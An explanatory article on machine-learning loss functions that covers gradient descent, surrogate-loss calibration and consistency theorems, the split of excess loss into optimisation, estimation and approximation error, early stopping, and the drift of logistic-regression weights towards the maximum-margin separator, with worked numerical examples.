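# Loss functions: how they direct learning, and why a minimised loss can miss the intended task

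## What a loss function is and how it sets the direction of learning

A loss function assigns a number to a model's output, where lower is better. If a weather model forecasts 18 degrees and the thermometer reads 21, the squared loss is 9, the square of the 3-degree error. The idea dates back to Laplace, and Abraham Wald reintroduced it to statistics in the middle of the twentieth century. In machine learning, training repeatedly changes the model in a direction that lowers the loss, so the choice of loss shapes what the model becomes. Some fields maximise a reward or a utility instead, which is equivalent. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that flipping the sign turns one problem into the other.

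People rarely want a low loss for its own sake. They want a filter that catches spam or a forecast they can use to stock a shop, and a model can reach a very low loss without being useful for either purpose. The gap between a low loss and a useful model has several parts, with separate causes.

### Weights, gradients and the update

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write it as h(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. The list can be long: the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had about 60 million. The loss ℓ compares the prediction with the correct answer y, and its average over the n training examples is the training loss, also called the empirical risk:

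training loss(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. For neural networks an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes with the chain rule of calculus. Where the slope is positive, lowering the weight lowers the loss; where it is negative, raising the weight does. Hence the update:

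new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The gradient describes only the slope of the loss at the current weights. A quality of the model that does not affect the loss does not affect the gradient either.

Calculating the gradient over millions of examples for every step takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to the statisticians Robbins and Monro, makes the same update using one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. A single step can raise the training loss, but as Bottou and colleagues explain, the important thing is that the steps point downhill on average.

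### Two losses, one dataset, opposite directions

One of the simplest models predicts the same constant, c, for every case. If the five training examples have the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, and c starts at 10, the data alone do not determine whether c should increase or decrease.

With mean squared loss, the training loss is [4c² + (c − 100)²] / 5, and its gradient is 2(c − 20). At c = 10 the gradient is −20, so the update raises c. With a learning rate of 0.1, c goes to 12, then 13.6, and on towards 20, the mean of the data. With mean absolute loss, the four zeros each contribute a slope of +1 and the single 100 contributes −1, so the average gradient at c = 10 is +0.6. The first update lowers c to 9.94, and later ones move it towards 0, the median.

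| c | Mean squared loss | Mean absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10 (start) | 1,700 | 26 |
| 20 (mean) | 1,600 | 32 |

Between 0 and 20, any change in the prediction that lowers one loss raises the other, because the two losses weight the examples differently. Under squared loss, an example's influence grows with its distance from the prediction, so the one distant value outweighs the four near ones. Absolute loss gives every example the same influence, so the four near values outweigh the distant one.

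The squared-loss case also shows that a single SGD step can move c in the wrong direction. At c = 10, a randomly drawn zero has gradient 20 and moves c down to 8, while the 100 has gradient −180 and moves it up to 28. Four draws in five therefore move c away from the mean. But the average value of c after one step is (4 × 8 + 28) / 5 = 12, the same as after a step using the full gradient.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general rule behind the toy example, that the mean of a distribution minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. It also shows how badly things go when people ignore this rule. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knows the process forecasts the true conditional mean each day, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lower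 squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a far lower absolute percentage error, about 14,000 against 258,000, because the smallest positive forecasts score best on the percentage measure. The statistician's knowledge is not at fault, since a forecaster with the same knowledge who issues the median instead has an absolute error of 0.86.

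The same thing happens when forecasting demand for products that sell only occasionally. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) reports that a flat forecast of zero is frequently "best" on mean absolute error when demand is highly intermittent, since zero is then the median. A shop that trained its forecaster on that loss and stocked accordingly would have empty shelves, although zero is a fair answer for somebody who wants to know what a typical day looks like. The loss has to match the question, and the optimiser cannot check whether it does.

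### What training measures and what its makers want

The loss discussed so far is the training loss. The population loss is the expected value of the same loss function over all the cases from which the training examples were drawn. Nobody has all those cases, so practitioners estimate the population loss on a validation set of examples they kept out of training.

Even the lowest possible training error does not guarantee good performance on new cases. Bottou and colleagues describe a function that achieves this minimum by memorising the training examples and returning the stored answer for each, while answering arbitrarily for everything else. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a section of the introductory textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls fitting the training data "only an intermediate goal".

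For a single classifier fixed in advance, the error rate measured on a sample approaches the true rate as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the measured rate on 1,000 examples within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% probability. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. But training picks a classifier because it does well on these particular examples, so a valid bound must cover every candidate at once. Such bounds loosen as the family of candidates grows richer. Bottou and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use them directly, since measuring error on held-out data is easier.

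The task loss is the measure of failure that a model's makers care about. In classification, it might be the share of wrong answers. This is easy to count but useless for gradient descent, because nudging a weight usually changes no answers. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the count jumps where an answer flips. Practitioners instead train on a surrogate loss, a stand-in with useful gradients. A common one is the log loss, ln(1 + e^(−hy)), where y is +1 or −1 and h is the model's score. A wrong answer with hy = −5 has a loss of 5.01, a near miss with hy = −0.1 has a loss of 0.74, and a right answer with hy = 2 still has a loss of 0.13. Any change in the score changes the log loss, so there is always a slope to follow. Theorems can settle, under stated conditions, whether minimising the surrogate also minimises the share of wrong answers. For other tasks, such as giving good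 advice, nobody can write down the task loss.

Language models usually train on cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples. A probability of 0.9 for the word that came next costs 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. (Log loss is the two-answer version.)

Even a perfect model would not bring cross-entropy to zero. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.611. A more confident model, at 90% and 10%, has 0.765. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that expected cross-entropy always equals the entropy of the answer given the input, which depends only on the data, plus a reducible error, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For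 the more confident model, those parts are 0.611 and 0.154. For whole texts, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the loss in successful training as approaching the entropy rate of the data from above. A low loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the entropy of the data, and a training loss well below that entropy is a sign of memorised examples.

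### The parts of the gap

The distance between a trained model's population loss and the lowest population loss that any function could reach is the excess population loss. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three terms:

| Term | Population loss of | minus population loss of |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation error | the model that training produced | the model in the family with the lowest training loss |
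| Estimation error | the model in the family with the lowest training loss | the model in the family with the lowest population loss |
| Approximation error | the model in the family with the lowest population loss | the best function of any kind |

The "family" is every function a given architecture can express with some setting of its weights. A richer family lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term to account for computing time. They concluded that when time is the constraint, stochastic methods give the best predictions despite being the worst optimisers, because they leave time to process more examples. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) later applied a version of this split to planning language models. It models the loss as the sum of the entropy of natural text, a term for limited model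 size, and a term for training on limited data in a single pass.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the three-way split to argue against what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its specified objective. Formally, the assumption is that the trained model minimises the population loss over all possible functions. They argue that it fails in every realistic setting because model families are limited, datasets are finite and optimisers stop short of the minimum. In this strict form, the assumption is surely false of any large network. They grant that the separate errors are well known, but complain that people seldom take the consequence seriously.

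Maier and colleagues mark all three terms as non-negative and infer that the assumption holds if and only if each is zero, but this is a slip because the optimisation term can be negative. Approximation and estimation error are non-negative because, in both cases, the model whose loss is subtracted has the lowest population loss in a set that contains the other model. In the optimisation term, the model whose loss is subtracted has the lowest *training* loss, so another model can have a lower population loss. Bottou and Bousquet define the term the same way but don't claim that it has a particular sign.

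For the constant predictor, suppose the five examples come from a population in which 100 occurs in 15% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the population mean is 15. Under squared loss, the excess population loss of a constant c is (c − 15)². Full training ends at c = 20, with an excess of 25. Starting at c = 10 with a learning rate of 0.25 and stopping after one step gives c = 15, which minimises the population loss. The excess is zero because the estimation error of 25 and the optimisation error of −25 cancel, and the approximation error is 0. The early stop helped only by luck. If the population mean had been 25, it would have produced an optimisation error of +75.

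Early stopping, which means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum, is an old and common technique. Maier and colleagues list it as a deliberate source of optimisation error, and when it works, that error term is negative. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They studied a linear classifier trained on log loss, with noisy labels and at least as many effective parameters as examples. With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess population loss goes to zero as the sample grows. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the population loss goes to infinity even as the training loss goes to zero. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which no practitioner knows, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find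 it.

In practice people look for that moment on validation data, and language models show the same pattern. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes over the data and then rose, while training loss kept falling. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at pass 16 of 100, then rose well above its level after a single pass. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same pattern with 300-million-parameter models and 200 million tokens. These runs were small and deliberately used little data. The problem comes from reusing examples. When every example is new, an SGD step follows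 the population loss on average, and Bottou and colleagues point out that the method then optimises expected loss directly.

The mistake does not make the Objective Satisfaction Assumption true. Total excess loss still cannot be negative, and for real systems it is almost certainly positive. But the sign of the optimisation error affects how to reduce that loss. If optimisation error could only add to the total, more optimisation would always be the remedy. Because it can be negative, the training loss can keep falling while the objective it stands for gets worse, even if that objective is the right one.

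Misspecification means that the population loss itself differs from the task loss. The zero forecast for slow-selling goods is a clear example, because it would stay at zero even with more data, a bigger model and a better optimiser. Maier and colleagues argue that misspecification is inevitable when the goal is to satisfy human preferences, which are vague and depend on context. They also note that no bound on excess loss carries over to the developer's real goal. Optimising a misspecified loss hard can also make the intended result worse, but that is a stronger claim and needs its own mathematical argument.

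Distribution shift adds further error. If the share of 100s in the example rises from 15% to 30% after training, the ideal constant moves from 15 to 30, and a model with zero excess loss on the old cases has an excess loss of 225 on the new ones. Maier and colleagues count this as estimation error because they define the population as whatever the system encounters after deployment. Keeping the two separate is more useful, since more data from the old source reduces estimation error but not the error from shift. Their examples include a vision model that recognises insects by the foliage behind them and fails when the background changes, and a recommender system that causes the shift itself by altering its users' behaviour.

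Each part requires a different kind of evidence. Held-out examples from the training source estimate population loss directly, so experiments can track optimisation and estimation error together. Separating the two requires the exact minimiser of the training loss, which theory can describe for simple models but nobody has for a large network. Approximation error is the loss above a floor that remains as data grows and the model's size stays fixed, and the height of that floor has to be estimated. Studying misspecification requires theorems that relate a surrogate to the task loss, mathematical models that specify both the goal and the proxy, or experiments that measure the task independently, because a loss curve carries no information about it. Studying shift requires cases from a different source, either constructed by an experimenter or occurring naturally. Systems in public use exhibit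 the whole gap at once, so they provide the most relevant evidence, but it is also the hardest to attribute to a cause.

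## Theorems on substitute losses: when minimising one also minimises task error

Gradient descent cannot minimise a classifier's error rate directly, because the rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, point out that finding the best linear classifier is NP-hard when no perfect one exists, so no known method of any kind stays fast as the problem grows.

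Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, and theorems relate the surrogate to the error rate. These theorems give strong guarantees for a model that can represent any function, but much weaker ones for the model families people use in practice. An example with a single weight shows the difference.

### Three losses as functions of the margin

Let the correct answer y be +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the model's score. The margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right. The 0–1 loss, whose average is the error rate, is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Three common surrogates also depend only on m:

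- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic loss (the log loss from the previous section): ln(1 + e^(−m))
- squared loss: (1 − m)², which equals (y − f(x))² because y² = 1

| Margin | 0–1 | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |

Oddly, the squared loss is four times as large for a right answer with a margin of 3 as for a score of zero. All three losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. When a linear model is trained on a convex loss, any local minimum is also a global minimum.

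### When a surrogate is calibrated

If the model can represent any function, it can set its score at each input separately. So take a single input where the answer is +1 with probability η. For a surrogate φ, a score of s has the expected loss

η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s)

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe call a loss φ calibrated if, whenever η differs from ½, minimising the expected loss over only those scores s that are zero or have the wrong sign gives a strictly higher value than minimising it over all scores.

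With η = 0.7, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.4s for scores s between −1 and 1. Its minimum is 0.6, at s = 1, while the lowest loss for a non-positive score is 1, at s = 0. The expected squared loss is 1 − 0.8s + s². Its minimum is 0.84, at s = 0.4, and the lowest loss for a non-positive score is again 1, at s = 0. The best score with the right sign therefore has a lower expected loss than the best score without it, by 0.4 for the hinge loss and 0.16 for the squared loss.

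Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The slope of the expected loss at s = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and +1 is the more likely answer, this slope is negative, so raising the score slightly from zero lowers the expected loss. Because the expected loss is convex, any minimum must then be at a positive score.

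A kink at zero can break this guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. It is convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. When η = 0.4, raising the score from zero increases the expected loss at a rate of 0.8, and lowering it increases the loss at a rate of 0.2. The expected loss is therefore lowest at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither answer. The hinge loss also has a kink, but it is at m = 1 and does not break the guarantee.

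### From excess loss to excess error

In practice nobody reaches the exact minimum, so it matters how much error can remain when the surrogate is only close to it. Define the excess error as the error rate minus the lowest that any function could achieve, and the excess surrogate loss likewise. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where ψ depends only on the surrogate. For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus the lowest expected loss when η = (1 + θ)/2. The example with η = 0.7 corresponds to θ = 0.4, so the differences of 0.4 and 0.16 are the values of ψ(0.4) for the two losses. In general ψ(θ) = θ for the hinge loss and θ² for the squared loss.

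If the excess loss is 0.01, the excess error is at most 0.01 for the hinge loss, √0.01 = 0.1 for the squared loss, and about 0.14 for the logistic loss. The logistic figure uses the bound √(2 × excess loss) from Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025).

These caps are tight, because for each of them some distribution comes arbitrarily close. Under the squared loss, if every input has a 55% chance of being +1, the best score is 0.1 everywhere, with an expected loss of 0.99. A model whose scores are slightly below zero has a loss of about 1, an excess of 0.01, but it is wrong 55% of the time, when the lowest possible error rate is 45%. Under the hinge loss, the same model has an excess loss of 0.1.

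The worst case occurs only when some inputs have two almost equally likely labels. If the likelier label at every input is right at least 90% of the time, a refinement in Zhong's thesis replaces the square-root bound with a linear one, and an excess squared loss of 0.01 then limits the excess error to at most 0.0125.

An excess of 0.01 may be harder to reach with one loss than with another, so these guarantees alone don't make the hinge loss the better choice overall. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, note that over T optimisation steps the excess of a smooth loss can shrink in proportion to 1/T, while that of the hinge loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T because of its kink. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, the excess is 0.0001 for the smooth loss and 0.01 for the hinge. The smooth loss's guarantee on error uses the square root of its excess, which is also 0.01,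 so the two guarantees are the same.

*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) established the square-root rate for widely used smooth losses. The proof relies on the loss being curved at zero. Mohri and Zhong avoid this condition with a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and bends smoothly outside that range. Their loss has the same linear bound as the hinge loss but is smooth everywhere. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with some labels deliberately corrupted, they report a 2.6% improvement over cross-entropy.

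### How a restricted model breaks the guarantee

The results so far assume that a model's score at one input does not constrain its scores at others. Real models share weights across inputs, which can make the guarantee fail entirely.

Let the model be f(x) = wx, with one weight. In 90% of cases x = 1 and the answer is +1; in the other 10%, x = 10 and the answer is −1. The margin is w in the large group and −10w in the small one. Any positive w gets the large group right and the small group wrong, for an error rate of 10%. Any negative w does the reverse, for an error rate of 90%. The expected hinge loss is

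L(w) = 0.9 × max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 + 10w)

and its slope has three values:

| Range of w | Slope from the 90% | Slope from the 10% | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| −0.1 to 1 | −0.9 | +1 | +0.1 |
| above 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The loss falls until w reaches −0.1 and rises after that, so its minimum is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.99. At w = −0.1, the score is −0.1 at x = 1, which is wrong, and −1 at x = 10, which is right. The model that minimises the hinge loss therefore misclassifies 90% of cases, although any positive w would misclassify only 10%.

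Gradient descent starting from w = 0.5 leads to the bad answer. At that point, the loss is 1.05 and the error rate is 10%. The slope is +0.1, so each step decreases w. When w passes zero, the error rate jumps to 90% while the loss keeps falling towards 0.99.

The cause is the leverage of the cases at x = 10. A change in w moves their scores ten times as far as the scores at x = 1, so this tenth of the cases can outweigh the rest. Switching to another calibrated convex loss does not help. At w = 0 the slope of the expected loss is φ′(0) × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), or −0.1 × φ′(0). Since φ′(0) is negative for every such loss, the slope is positive and the minimiser lies below zero. More data and better optimisation do not help either, because w = −0.1 is the exact minimiser of the population loss.

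A richer family that includes an intercept helps in this case. The function f(x) = (11 − 2x)/9 is +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 10, so the hinge loss and the error rate are both zero. But an intercept does not always help. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any convex loss and any small error rate, there is a dataset on which some linear classifier achieves that error rate while the one that minimises the loss misclassifies almost every case. In one version of their construction, 98% of cases lie at ±0.01 with a label that matches their sign, and 2% lie at ±1 with the opposite label. Predicting the sign of x is wrong on 2% of cases, but minimising a calibrated convex loss gives the reverse rule, which is wrong on 98%. An intercept makes no difference because the data are symmetric about zero.

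The hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so the average hinge loss is an upper limit on the error rate, whatever the model family. A classifier with a population hinge loss of 0.02 misclassifies at most 2% of cases. Bartlett and colleagues show that any calibrated loss has this property after multiplication by a suitable constant. A small surrogate loss therefore ensures a low error rate even in a restricted family, but a minimised loss may not if it is still large, as in the one-weight example, where it was 0.99.

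The same fact yields a guarantee when some classifier separates most cases by a good margin. Ben-David and colleagues scale the inputs to length at most 1 and suppose that some linear classifier, with weights of length at most B, achieves a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. Its hinge loss is then at most about (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's hinge loss is no higher, and its error rate cannot exceed its hinge loss, so the same bound applies to its error rate. With ν = 0.1% and B = 20, the error rate is at most 2.1%. No convex loss can improve this worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of two, and the squared and exponential losses do much worse when B is large. In the one-weight example, rescaled to fit, B = 10 and ν = 10%, so the bound is 110%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

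### H-consistency bounds and the minimisability gap

More recent work builds the model family into the theorem. H stands for the hypothesis set, which is the family of functions that the model can express. An H-consistency bound measures excess from the best member of the family instead of from the best function of any kind. In the form that Mohri and Zhong use, it reads

excess error + gap for the error ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + gap for the surrogate)

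For families that can produce any score at any given input, Γ is the identity for the hinge loss and a square root, up to a constant, for the usual smooth losses. Tighter limits on the family weaken the bound. In Zhong's results for linear models, capping the intercept at 0.5 doubles the factor for the hinge loss. The thesis also covers neural networks with one hidden layer.

The gap in the formula is the minimisability gap, which is the difference between two losses. The first is the lowest expected loss that any single member of the family achieves. The second is the lowest loss that the family could achieve at each input if it had to deal with that input alone, averaged over inputs. The gap is therefore the increase in loss that comes from using one set of weights for every input.

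In the one-weight example, a weight of 1 gives zero hinge loss at x = 1 and a weight of −0.1 gives zero hinge loss at x = 10, so choosing the weight separately for each input would give an average loss of zero. The best single weight has a loss of 0.99, so the surrogate gap is 0.99. The best single-weight error rate is 0.1, so the gap for the error is 0.1. At w = −0.1, the excess surrogate loss is 0 and the excess error is 0.8, so the bound becomes 0.8 + 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.99. This holds, but it implies only that the error rate is at most 99%.

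The bound therefore identifies the source of the problem but does not remove it. The gap is zero when a single function in the family is the best choice at every input, which is always possible if the family contains all functions. Mohri and Zhong note that the gap never exceeds the approximation error and is often smaller. For example, if a family limits scores to between −0.5 and 0.5 but is otherwise unrestricted, and the labels contain no noise, the hinge loss cannot fall below 0.5. The approximation error is then 0.5, but the gap is zero because a single function attains a loss of 0.5 at every input.

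A very large network may come close to that ideal, but a practitioner cannot check whether it does. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the family and the data "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". *Beyond Surrogates*, a 2026 paper on evaluation metrics, credits this line of work with "a robust theoretical explanation" of how machine learning trains its models. That is too generous while the term that determines whether the bound is informative remains unknown.

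The bounds are still useful for comparing losses. Zhong studies a family of losses with a parameter τ, where τ = 1 gives cross-entropy. For n classes and τ from 1 up to 2, the error side is at most √(2 × n^(τ−1) × the loss side). At τ = 1, the bound doesn't depend on the number of classes. At τ = 1.5 with 10,000 classes, it is ten times looser. The gaps shrink as τ grows, which favours larger values of τ, but where the gaps are already small, cross-entropy has the best guarantee. Zhong suggests that this partly explains why cross-entropy is popular.

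### What is known about inconsistent surrogates

With more than two classes, minimising some popular losses need not minimise task error, even for unrestricted models. One example is Crammer and Singer's multi-class hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − g), where g is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Equal scores give an expected loss of 1, while raising the first class's score by 1 gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Equal scores minimise the expected loss, so the minimum does not identify the first class as the best guess. This happens whenever no class has a probability above one half, and Zhong proves that in general no useful H-consistency bound exists for this loss.

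Yet people have used it successfully for years. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, complain that most analyses stop once they have shown a surrogate to be inconsistent. They ask how much minimising such a surrogate can still reduce task error.

They use the calibration function from *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017). For each ε, this function gives the smallest excess surrogate loss possible when the excess task loss is at least ε. If the function is zero up to some level η and positive above it, minimising the surrogate guarantees only that the task loss is within η of the best possible. Both papers deal with structured prediction, where a model produces many linked answers at once, such as a label for every word in a sentence.

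In that setting, a consistent surrogate can be useless in practice. Twenty yes-or-no labels have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. If the task loss counts a prediction as wrong unless all twenty labels are right, guaranteeing an excess task error below ε with a standard quadratic surrogate requires an excess surrogate loss below ε²/(4 × 2²⁰). For ε = 0.1, that is about 2.4 billionths. If the task loss is instead the share of wrong labels, the bound avoids the exponential factor, provided the family of scores has a matching structure.

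Osokin and colleagues also show that an inconsistent set-up can be worth using. In one of their examples, the task loss gives 40% of its weight to the exact label and 60% to the right group of labels. An inconsistent set-up cannot guarantee an excess task loss below 0.2, but above that level its calibration function grows exponentially faster than the consistent one's. The number of training steps in the guarantee varies with the inverse square of this function, so a value ten times larger means a hundred times fewer steps. Struminsky and colleagues find a similar trade-off between speed and the best reachable accuracy for labels arranged in a tree. Experiments also support looking beyond calibration. Zhong cites work by Long and Servedio in which losses consistent for the chosen family of functions, but not for all functions, clearly outperformed a loss that was consistent for all functions.

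Robustness to tampering is a harder case, where the task loss counts an answer as wrong if any tiny change to the input, within a set size, would make it wrong. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) prove that the convex losses people commonly use for this are not calibrated for several important model families. They also prove that calibration does not guarantee consistency in this setting, refuting a claim published the year before. They show that without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent for restricted model families.

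The results are better for unrestricted models. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for consistency: the average of φ(m) and φ(−m) is below φ(0) for some m. No convex loss meets this condition, because convexity makes the average at least φ(0). A loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 1, and is flat on either side, does meet it, with an average of 0.5 at m = 1. Without convexity, however, gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum.

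### What the theorems assume

All these results require an explicit task loss. Most use the 0–1 loss, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that in the one-weight example a mistake at x = 10 does 20 times as much harm as a mistake at x = 1. A positive w then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and w = −0.1 has an expected harm of 0.9. So w = −0.1, which looked like a failure under the 0–1 loss, is now the better classifier, although neither the surrogate nor the data has changed. Where nobody can write down the task loss, as with giving good advice, a surrogate's consistency can't be defined. Cross-entropy's guarantee for a language model covers only how often its top guess for the next word is wrong.

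The theorems also assume that the cases a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Osokin and colleagues state this assumption when they define the goal of learning. The earlier classifier f(x) = (11 − 2x)/9 has zero hinge loss and zero error on its training distribution. If cases at x = 6 with the answer +1 start to appear after training, it scores each one −1/9 and gets them all wrong. No calibration theorem rules this out, because the training distribution contains no cases at x = 6, so the average loss over it does not depend on the score there.

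## Theorems on where gradient descent goes when a loss has no finite minimum

The calibration theorems describe a model at or near the minimum of its loss, but sometimes no finite weights attain that minimum. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles every margin m, which lowers the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). Repeated doubling brings the training loss ever closer to zero, but no finite weights reach it. The same is true of cross-entropy with any number of classes.

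The logistic loss lacks a finite minimum only on separable data, meaning data on which some setting of the weights gets every example right. If ten examples share the input x = 1 and one of them has the opposite label, the loss has a finite minimum at w = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.9. Such conflicts are rare with large models. When the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, a linear model can fit any labels, including wrong ones.

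### One weight under two losses

Take a single example with x = 1 and the answer +1, and a weight that starts at 0. Let the steps be so small that descent is continuous, with time equal to the number of steps times the learning rate.

Under the squared loss (1 − w)², the weight at time t is 1 − e^(−2t). By time 10 it is within a few billionths of 1, where the loss and its gradient are both zero.

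Under the logistic loss, the weight rises at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). Solving that equation gives w + e^w = t + 1.

| Time | Weight | Loss | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

The weight grows without bound, but each hundredfold increase in time adds only about 4.6 to it. The weight would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ units of time to reach 40.

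### The direction of the weights

With several weights, their direction matters more than their length, because the direction alone determines which answers a linear classifier gives. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where it goes. For separable data, a small enough learning rate and any starting point, the weights at step t are

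w(t) = ŵ × ln t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually swamps it and the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that keeps the closest training example as far away as possible. Statisticians had long computed it by asking for it explicitly, in the method called the support vector machine. The logistic loss contains no such request. The preference for this separator is an implicit bias, a tendency of the algorithm to reach some solutions and not others when the loss does not distinguish them.

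The theorem also shows that the loss falls as 1/t, while the direction converges only as 1/ln t. A training set of two examples shows how different these speeds are. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with the answer +1, and the total loss is the sum of their losses. The best boundary has w₂/w₁ = 0.5 and is 0.894 away from both examples. Each weight affects only one example, so the one-weight solution applies to each weight separately.

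| Time | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Distance of the closer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0128 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| 10,000 | 0.000125 | 0.575 | 0.867 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.550 | 0.876 |
| limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.894 |

Between time 100 and time 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, but the shortfall in distance shrinks only by a factor of about three, from 0.058 to 0.018. Long before the boundary stopped moving, someone watching the loss would conclude that training had finished.

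The closest examples determine the direction because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When the weight vector has length 5, their margins are 5 and 10, and the closer example contributes about 150 times as much (e⁵). At length 10, the factor is about 22,000. Almost all further movement then comes from the closer example, which pushes the boundary away until another example is equally close. In the limit, the weights are a combination of only the closest examples (the "support vectors"), which defines the maximum-margin separator.

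This argument fails for a loss with a heavier tail. If an example's contribution shrank as 1/m³, the closer of those two examples would contribute eight times as much at every length, and the farther one would never lose its influence. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that polynomial tails of this kind do not lead to the maximum-margin separator, while a broad family of faster-falling tails does. It also shows that convergence for the exponential loss speeds up if each step is made larger as the gradient shrinks. The shortfall in margin then falls as ln t/√t, which after a million steps is 0.014, compared with 0.072 with fixed steps, ignoring constants. The hinge loss is exactly zero once every margin reaches 1, so descent typically stops at a finite point that depends on where it started.

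### How the optimiser and the network change the solution

With squared loss, the weights that gradient descent reaches depend on where it starts. For the single example x = (1, 2) with target 1, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent goes to the nearest such pair, which is (0.2, 0.4) from a start at zero and (0.6, 0.2) from a start at (1, 1). With logistic loss, both starts lead to the direction (1, 2), because the weights grow until the starting values are negligible in comparison.

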